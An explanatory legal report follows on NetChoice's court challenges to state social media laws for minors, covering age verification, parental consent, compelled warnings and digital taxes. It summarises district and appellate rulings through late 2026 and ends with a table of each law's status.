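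Utah's appeal depends largely on how the act defines the companies it covers. The state argues that the definition has nothing to do with content and that the court should therefore apply a more lenient test. The Tenth Circuit judges pressed the state's lawyer on this point at the hearing on 20 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Utah Social Media Law Appeals Panel Ponders ‘Covered Websites’* (2025). They do not appear to have ruled yet.

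Arkansas passed two more laws in 2025, and NetChoice challenged both in one lawsuit that June. Act 901 bars platforms from using designs, algorithms or features that they know could lead a user to suicide, drug purchases, an eating disorder or addiction to social media. Each violation can cost $10,000. Judge Brooks blocked Act 901 in December 2025 because it probably prohibited too much protected speech relative to its legitimate uses.

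Brooks blocked Act 900, a reworked version of Act 689, on 20 April 2026, the day before it was due to take effect. Antoinette Grajeda of the Arkansas Advocate reported that NetChoice was likely to succeed in arguing that a ban on "addictive practices" was too vague. Arkansas could fix that problem by defining the term, but Brooks's broader objection would be harder to fix. He wrote, in a passage quoted in NetChoice's *First Amendment to Arkansas*, that a state may not impose "small burdens on vast quantities of speech for no appreciable benefit". NetChoice was still arguing against both acts in October 2026.

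In June 2026 Senior Judge John Gerrard blocked the age checks and parental-consent rules in Nebraska's social media law, finding that they probably violated the rights of both users and companies. He left in place a requirement that platforms give parents a dashboard for monitoring posts and messages on a minor's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). A dashboard does not stop anyone from opening an account or require adults to identify themselves, so it avoids the two features that have caused states the most trouble. If the distinction holds up, legislatures can give parents more control without restricting who can use a site.

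### Virginia's one-hour limit

Virginia's SB 854 required platforms to use commercially reasonable methods to find out which users were under 16, and to limit those users to one hour a day on each service unless a parent changed the limit. The law's effective date was 1 January 2026, about six weeks after NetChoice sued. Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles heard the injunction request on 16 January and granted it on 27 February, so NetChoice did not stop this law before its effective date, as it had in some other cases.

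Taske, the Center's co-director, compared the limit to forcing people to read a book in one-hour chunks. The comparison is a little unfair to Virginia, since a parent could lift the limit and a child could move to another app when the hour ran out. But Virginia had exempted news, sports, entertainment, online shopping and interactive gaming sites. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Age Verification Law in Virginia Barred by Court* (2026) reported that Giles found these exemptions made the law a content-based restriction.

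Exemptions had hurt Arkansas in the Act 689 case too. A law without them would also limit a teenager's time on news and shopping sites, which would burden more speech and annoy more voters. But each exemption for a type of content gives NetChoice another argument for strict scrutiny.

Virginia appealed to the Fourth Circuit on 3 March. It also asked for the injunction to be suspended during the appeal. NetChoice opposed that request in a filing that Law360's *NetChoice v. Jason S. Miyares* reported on 1 May.

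### Compelled warnings

States have also tried to make platforms warn users about social media, an idea that had support from both parties. In September 2024, 42 state attorneys general urged Congress to require a surgeon general's warning on social media, according to Clark.

Colorado's HB 24-1136, due to take effect on 1 January 2026, required platforms to show minors information about the effects of social media on their health. In *NetChoice v. Weiser* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2025), the judge blocked the requirement on 6 November 2025, treating the messages as compelled speech. Courts often let states require plain factual disclosures in commercial advertising, but the judge classed these disclosures as non-commercial.

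The judge accepted that Colorado was legitimately trying to protect children, but thought it had other ways to do so. The state could reward companies that chose to display warnings, or it could deliver the warnings to minors itself, Colorado Public Radio's *Federal court pauses Colorado law requiring social media warnings for younger users* (2025) reported. Judy Amabile, a Democratic state senator and one of the law's main sponsors, called it "so benign". The requirement was lighter than an age check or a ban, and the alternatives might not work as well, since a public campaign does not reach teenagers at the moment they open an app. The ruling suggests that imposing only a light burden does little to protect a law from challenge when the state chooses the words.

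Colorado filed its opening appeal brief in May 2026, but its attorney general dropped the appeal on 2 December, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026) by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief supporting NetChoice. The injunction therefore stays in place, but no appeals court has reviewed it, and judges elsewhere are free to disagree.

Minnesota's law requires a mental health warning on the login page for all users, not just minors. NetChoice calls the law a "backdoor" to regulating speech. The case is before Judge Nancy Brasel, according to Law360's *NetChoice v. Ellison et al* (2026), and at the end of July the two sides were still arguing over whether the law could stand. Because everyone sees the warning, Minnesota doesn't have to check ages, but the state is also interrupting adults to discourage them from reading lawful speech.

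NetChoice sued New York on 13 November 2026 over S4505, which also requires warning messages. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes the law as forcing websites to act as the state's mouthpieces. The same argument succeeded in Colorado.

### Design codes and taxes

Maryland's Kids Code, based on the same idea as California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, is still in effect nearly two years after NetChoice sued. NetChoice's case page lists no request for a preliminary injunction, which is unusual for the Center. On 24 November 2025 the district court refused to dismiss the suit. It found that NetChoice had adequately alleged violations of the First and Fourteenth Amendments and a conflict with federal law, according to Perkins Coie's *NetChoice Challenge of Maryland Kids Code Moves Forward*.

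The law firm Perkins Coie calls this a win, but it is a small one, because at that stage a judge asks only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true. The parties then began exchanging evidence, and in July 2026 the judge let NetChoice revise its complaint again. NetChoice may have decided that, after *Moody*, challenging a code with many separate duties requires a fuller factual record. In South Carolina, however, it asked for an injunction against a similar code one month after suing.

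NetChoice is also challenging Chicago's social media tax, which began in 2026 and exempts services with fewer than 100,000 users. It argues that the exemption punishes media companies for having large audiences, and relies on a 1983 Supreme Court decision striking down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on large newspapers. It also argues that the tax breaks a federal law against discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce, because social clubs and community centers do not pay it. NetChoice filed this case in state court, probably because federal law generally bars federal courts from blocking state and local taxes.

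Illinois then adopted a similar monthly fee for the whole state, starting in 2027. The lowest rate is 10 cents per active user for companies with 100,000 to 500,000 Illinois users, according to TaxProf Blog's *Illinois Enacts Several New Digital Taxes* (2026). The same bill included a digital advertising tax. On 2 June 2026 NetChoice asked Governor JB Pritzker, who had proposed the social media fee, to veto both taxes. After they became law, NetChoice filed a separate complaint against each, according to its *Litigation Center* page (NetChoice).

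### Florida and Texas after *Moody*

Neither the Florida nor the Texas content-moderation case has reached a final judgment since *Moody*. In June 2026, Judge Hinkle refused to give either side summary judgment on Florida's SB 7072.

Hinkle did settle one important point in NetChoice's favor. He found no genuine dispute that standards played a significant role in how the six platforms in the plaintiffs' motion selected and organized posts, so the First Amendment protects that work. Florida had tried to reopen this question, but Hinkle noted that he, the Eleventh Circuit and the Supreme Court had already rejected its position.

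The case must still go to trial. Techdirt, which strongly supports NetChoice's position, blames the Supreme Court for this, since Hinkle also called the law "literally impossible" to obey. The ruling shows how much harder *Moody* made these cases. In 2021 Hinkle blocked the law about a month after the plaintiffs sued, but five years later they won the argument about six major platforms and still could not avoid a trial.

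There has been less news about the Texas HB 20 case. In June 2026, Techdirt described the Texas and Florida cases as still in the courts but reported a new ruling only in Florida. NetChoice's review of 2025 does not mention any progress in Texas.

### NetChoice's own tally

NetChoice called 2025 a "banner year", with ten new cases and four permanent injunctions. That count matches the table, which lists permanent injunctions in the cases over Arkansas Act 689, the Ohio and Louisiana laws, and Maryland's advertising tax. The Maryland injunction is much narrower than the others. It lets companies tell customers that the tax has raised prices, but it does not block the tax itself, and the district judge issued it only after the Fourth Circuit had sided with NetChoice.

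The Sixth Circuit reversed the Ohio injunction on 18 June 2026, but on 17 August it put that decision on hold while NetChoice seeks Supreme Court review, so Ohio still cannot enforce the law, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now* (2026). Arkansas and Louisiana are appealing their losses.

The figure of ten new cases is harder to reproduce. NetChoice lists nine states and the federal suit over digital payments, which makes ten. But one of the nine is Florida, and NetChoice's website dates its most recent Florida case to 2024. The review mentions setbacks in three appeals courts but leaves out Tennessee, where NetChoice lost in the district court.

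## What have the appeals courts and the Supreme Court decided?

NetChoice has done much worse in the appeals courts than in the district courts. Since the start of 2025, appeals courts have let Florida, Georgia and Mississippi enforce social media laws that district judges had blocked. The Sixth Circuit has also ruled for Ohio, but put its ruling on hold. Florida's is the only case in which a majority of an appeals panel has concluded that limits on minors' accounts probably satisfy the First Amendment. Ohio and Georgia won mainly because NetChoice had not proved enough to have a whole law struck down.

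### The Sixth Circuit: Ohio and Tennessee

Ohio's Parental Notification by Social Media Operators Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account. NetChoice sued ten days before the act was due to take effect in January 2024. Judge Algenon Marbley blocked it, first temporarily and then, in April 2025, permanently. On 18 June 2026 the Sixth Circuit reversed by two votes to one and told Marbley to enter judgment for Ohio. The judges, Clay, Batchelder and Ritz, wrote three separate opinions in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026) and disagreed on more than the outcome.

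| Question | Clay (for Ohio) | Batchelder (for Ohio) | Ritz (dissenting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can NetChoice assert children's rights? | No | No | Yes |
| Does strict scrutiny apply? | Yes | Doubtful, not decided | Yes |
| Does the act satisfy the First Amendment? | Yes | Not decided | No |
| Is the act too vague? | No | No | Not decided |

Judge Eric Clay thought NetChoice had a conflict of interest with the children it claimed to speak for, because its members make money by keeping children online. He thought a well-informed child might prefer Ohio's protection to NetChoice's idea of free speech. NetChoice relied on the bookseller case that Judge Brooks had accepted in Arkansas. Clay replied that a sale in a shop is a single transaction, while opening a social media account starts a lasting relationship on one-sided terms.

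This distinction is imperfect, because the beer seller in the 1976 case also spoke for customers while profiting from a product that could harm them. Clay limited the point to the facts of the Ohio case and did not expect the same result where a platform and its users want the same thing.

NetChoice could still rely on its members' own speech. Clay accepted that choosing posts for a feed is protected expression and that the consent rule burdens it. He applied strict scrutiny because the act treats sites differently based on their content. The act lists subject matter, music and child celebrities among the signs that a site attracts children, and it exempts comment sections on established news sites.

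Clay then found that the act passed strict scrutiny, which laws rarely do. In 2011 the Supreme Court had struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the evidence of harm was weak. Clay considered Ohio's evidence stronger. It included a US Surgeon General's advisory that cited a study of 6,595 adolescents. Those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health. NetChoice objected that nearly all the research was correlational, so it could not show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use more of it. Clay answered that such doubts would at most justify a trial, not a judgment for NetChoice.

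He also thought the burden was small and suited to the harm, which he attributed to children using these sites unsupervised. He accepted Ohio's argument that companies could avoid penalties if they stopped requiring children to agree to a contract. That is a generous reading, because the act requires companies to deny access when a parent does not consent.

Judge Alice Batchelder ruled that NetChoice had not made the comparison of valid and invalid applications that *Moody* requires. She did not decide whether the act was constitutional. The two sides had agreed to use no expert testimony and to skip discovery, the formal exchange of evidence. That probably sped up the case, but it left NetChoice with little material for the comparison.

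MediaPost's *NetChoice To Ask SCOTUS To Block Ohio Parental Consent Law* described the panel as upholding the law 2–1. That describes the outcome fairly, but only one judge found the act constitutional. Another found it unconstitutional, and the third did not reach the question. Two of the three applied strict scrutiny, which NetChoice can use in other cases.

The Sixth Circuit refused to reconsider the decision on 5 August, according to MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026). On 17 August the panel paused its ruling so that NetChoice could petition the Supreme Court. The pause lasts until the justices dispose of the case, but it ends early if NetChoice does not file within 90 days of the final judgment, according to the Sixth Circuit's order in *NetChoice, LLC v. David Yost* (2026). Counting from the 5 August refusal, that period ran out on 3 November.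 MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) still described the petition as "upcoming" on 23 October, and it is unclear whether NetChoice has since filed it.

NetChoice did better against Tennessee, whose law requires a parent's consent for anyone under 18. The district judge refused an injunction in June 2025 because NetChoice had not shown irreparable harm. In late August 2026 the Sixth Circuit revived NetChoice's effort to block the law, MediaPost reported. The ruling gives NetChoice another chance at an injunction but does not itself stop Tennessee from enforcing the law. After the Ohio decision, NetChoice will probably have to base its case mainly on its members' speech rather than their users' rights.

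### The Eleventh Circuit: Florida and Georgia

Florida's HB 3 is NetChoice's clearest defeat. Judge Mark Walker blocked the law in June 2025, but the Eleventh Circuit stayed his injunction that November by two votes to one, as Calvert recounts in *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media* (2026). Judge Elizabeth Branch's majority opinion in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025) let Florida enforce the law during the appeal. On 14 October 2026, a panel unanimously vacated the injunction.

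Judge Kevin Newsom considered HB 3 content-neutral because it applies to platforms with features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, whatever people discuss on them. He wrote that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media*, 2026). The panel found the law "likely constitutional" (Rohrer, *Federal appeals court upholds Florida's social media law*, 2026), so this was not a final judgment.

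Florida wrote a definition that largely avoids the content-based distinctions that hurt Arkansas and Virginia, and other legislatures can copy it.

Florida began enforcing HB 3 before Walker's injunction. In April 2025 it sued Snap, which owns Snapchat, accusing it of using addictive features and letting children aged 13 and younger open accounts. That August, a federal judge refused to order Snap to comply. The Eleventh Circuit vacated that refusal on the same day as the HB 3 ruling and sent the case to state court, The Straits Times reported. Florida's courts may therefore interpret HB 3 in a dispute about one company's product before NetChoice's case reaches a final judgment.

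Newsom also wrote the next day's ruling for Georgia, and Judges Robert Luck and Gerald Tjoflat joined it. Georgia's SB 351 requires platforms to check every user's age, get parental consent for children under 16, and limit the personal data they use to show those children ads. The panel lifted the injunction without deciding whether these rules were constitutional. In extracts published by Reason, a libertarian magazine, Newsom faulted NetChoice for not providing "even a full list of its own members" that the law covered. NetChoice had named nine sites as examples and said the law covered others, but had not identified any that host unprotected speech.

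District judges had been more lenient. Marbley in Ohio and Brooks in Arkansas saw no need to study each site separately, but Newsom wanted the full list. He acknowledged that the Eleventh Circuit had learned this lesson "the hard way", when the Supreme Court vacated its earlier ruling in *Moody*. Newsom had also written that ruling, which mostly favored NetChoice, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida law banning social media censorship is likely unconstitutional, 11th Circuit says*. Hostility to NetChoice's view of the First Amendment is therefore unlikely to explain the Georgia loss.

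NetChoice should be able to supply some of the missing evidence easily, because it knows who its members are and can ask them which services the law covers. Describing every other company's service is harder, although Newsom said that sufficiently detailed argument might substitute for hard facts.

NetChoice's other two claims failed. The district judge had found Georgia's requirement of "commercially reasonable" age checks too vague, but NetChoice had never made that argument, so the judge could not grant relief on it. Section 230 did not protect targeted advertising because Georgia was regulating how platforms use personal data to choose ads, rather than holding them responsible for what others had written. Georgia can now enforce the law, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*.

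### The Fifth Circuit: Mississippi and Texas

Mississippi's HB 1126 requires platforms to verify ages, get parental consent for minors' accounts and try to keep harmful material from minors. A district judge blocked it on 1 July 2024, the day the Supreme Court decided *Moody*. In April 2025 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and told the judge to do the analysis *Moody* requires. The judge blocked the law again that June, this time only as it applied to eight NetChoice members. In July the Fifth Circuit stayed the new injunction without explanation, and NetChoice asked the Supreme Court to lift the stay.

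On 14 August 2025, the Supreme Court refused NetChoice's request to block the Mississippi law, so the state could enforce it. The Court gave no reasons, and no justice publicly dissented. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was likely unconstitutional under the Court's precedents, but he voted against NetChoice because it had not shown that the balance of harms favored it.

The result was bad for NetChoice's strategy because the group had narrowed its request to named companies, much as critics of its facial challenges recommend, and still lost. Kavanaugh also considered NetChoice's likelihood of winning on the merits separately from the balance of harms, though judges in speech cases usually treat the two as almost the same question. His opinion helps NetChoice argue its case, but it gives only one justice's view, and an emergency order does not settle whether the law is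 constitutional.

NetChoice did better at the Fifth Circuit in the Texas HB 18 case, decided on 24 July 2026. HB 18 requires social media companies to keep users they know to be minors from seeing content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" suicide, eating disorders, substance abuse, bullying and other harms. NetChoice and CCIA had challenged the whole law, but the district judge blocked only this duty to monitor and filter posts. Judge Dana Douglas's opinion in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026) kept the duty blocked because it conflicts with Section 230.

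The panel did not decide whether filtering also violates the First Amendment, so the win does little to help NetChoice against laws that limit accounts without making platforms responsible for other people's posts. But the panel did not require NetChoice to survey every application of the law, the requirement that defeated it in Georgia. The opinion may also help NetChoice show harm, since Douglas wrote that the factors for an injunction "in effect collapse with the merits" in this kind of case, though that is hard to reconcile with the result in Mississippi.

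Other plaintiffs, including a student group, a 16-year-old, an adult who posts about bipolar disorder and an advertising agency, had obtained a broader injunction against HB 18. The Fifth Circuit ruled that they lacked standing to challenge the filtering and advertising rules because the law regulates companies, not the plaintiffs. Under existing precedent, it also rejected their challenge to the age-verification rule, which covers only services on which more than a third of the material is obscene or harmful to minors. The panel therefore did not approve age checks for ordinary social media. Texas can now enforce the age-verification rule and the limits on advertising to minors.

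Together, the Ohio and Texas decisions could make users' rights hard for anyone to assert. Clay worried that NetChoice would not represent children faithfully, but the young people who sued in Texas could not challenge the filtering rule themselves. The problem may be less serious for laws on accounts, because a child whom a platform turns away has a much more direct injury than one who fears that a filter might remove useful posts.

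### The Ninth Circuit: two California laws

California's SB 976 restricts personalized feeds for minors unless a parent consents. It also limits notifications, sets default privacy options and, from 2027, will require companies to estimate users' ages. A district judge blocked only part of the law in December 2024, so NetChoice appealed to get more of it blocked.

In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit mostly sided with California. It held that NetChoice could not bring as-applied claims about feeds on its members' behalf, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works. The facial challenge to the feed rule also failed, because some feeds may not express anything. The court said it was too early to rule on the age checks. NetChoice won its challenge to a default setting that hides the number of likes on a post. The court treated that setting as a content-based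 restriction and held that it failed strict scrutiny.

The standing ruling confirms that a trade association is poorly suited to bringing as-applied claims. In the Ninth Circuit, Google or Meta would probably have to bring its own challenge to limits on its feed.

The Ninth Circuit has ruled twice on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. In August 2024 it upheld the block on a requirement that companies write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. It vacated the rest of the first injunction because the district judge had not examined the other provisions as *Moody* requires. The judge blocked the entire act again in March 2025, and on 12 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit left only part of it blocked.

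### The Fourth Circuit: Maryland's advertising tax

NetChoice's most complete appellate victory was against Maryland's prohibition on companies passing the state's digital advertising tax on to customers as a separate fee or line on a bill. The state could not easily stop companies from raising prices, so the prohibition mainly stopped them from showing customers why prices had gone up.

In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit unanimously held that the prohibition violated the First Amendment, reversing a district judge who had upheld it. The facial challenge was manageable because the prohibition did essentially one thing.

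### NetChoice's Supreme Court record

NetChoice, which claims victories at the Supreme Court, has one temporary win, one mixed decision and one loss there. The win came in May 2022, when the justices voted five to four to block Texas's HB 20 again during the appeal. The majority gave no reasons. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *11th Circuit Substantially Upholds Injunction Against Florida Social Media Law*, thought the order was a strong signal of the Court's view, but noted that the Fifth Circuit had yet to decide the appeal itself. The Fifth Circuit then ruled for Texas despite the order.

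It is harder to say whether NetChoice won *Moody*. It gained a strong opinion on content moderation, but has since lost cases because of the test the decision set for facial challenges. The 2025 Mississippi order was a clear loss, despite Kavanaugh's comments.

CCIA makes the more practical claim that the two groups stopped the Texas and Florida moderation laws from taking effect. This is mostly right, and blocking the laws may matter more to the companies than the legal doctrine. But Texas's law was briefly in force in May 2022, and the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce some disclosure rules, including one requiring platforms to publish their moderation standards. The Supreme Court has never issued a final ruling striking down a state law in a NetChoice case.

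### Which laws can states enforce?

Several appeals are still undecided. The Eighth Circuit has yet to rule on Arkansas's appeal over Act 689 and will also hear a Nebraska case. MediaPost's *NetChoice Wants Court To Block Nebraska Minor-Monitoring Law* (2026) reports that NetChoice appealed on 24 July 2026 over the part of that state's law that lets parents monitor minors' messages. The table gives each law's last reported status.

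| Law | Latest appellate step | Result for NetChoice | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida HB 3 | Eleventh Circuit, 14 October 2026 | Lost 3–0; law likely valid | Enforceable |
| Georgia SB 351 | Eleventh Circuit, 15 October 2026 | Lost 3–0; too little proof | Enforceable |
| Mississippi HB 1126 | Supreme Court, 14 August 2025 | Lost emergency request | Enforceable |
| Tennessee social media law | Sixth Circuit, late August 2026 | Won; challenge revived | Enforceable unless a court blocks it |
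| Ohio parental notification act | Sixth Circuit, 18 June 2026 | Lost 2–1; too little proof | Blocked in October 2026, pending a Supreme Court petition |
| Texas HB 18 | Fifth Circuit, 24 July 2026 | Won on filtering under Section 230 | Filtering duty blocked; most other rules enforceable |
| California SB 976 | Ninth Circuit, September 2025 | Mixed | Feed limits enforceable; like-count rule blocked |
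| California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | Ninth Circuit, 12 March 2026 | Mixed | Partly blocked |
| Maryland ban on itemizing its advertising tax | Fourth Circuit, August 2025 | Won 3–0 | Ban blocked; tax still in force |
| Florida SB 7072 and Texas HB 20 | Supreme Court, 1 July 2024 | Mixed; both appeals rulings vacated | No final judgment |
| Arkansas Act 689 | Eighth Circuit appeal | Undecided | Blocked |
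| Nebraska Parental Rights in Social Media Act | Eighth Circuit appeal | Undecided | Age and consent rules blocked; monitoring rule enforceable |
| Louisiana Act 456 | Fifth Circuit appeal | Undecided | Blocked for ten NetChoice members |
| Virginia SB 854 | Fourth Circuit appeal | Undecided | Blocked |
| Utah Minor Protection in Social Media Act | Tenth Circuit appeal | Undecided | Blocked |
| Colorado HB 24-1136 | State dropped its appeal, 2 December 2026 | Injunction stands | Blocked |
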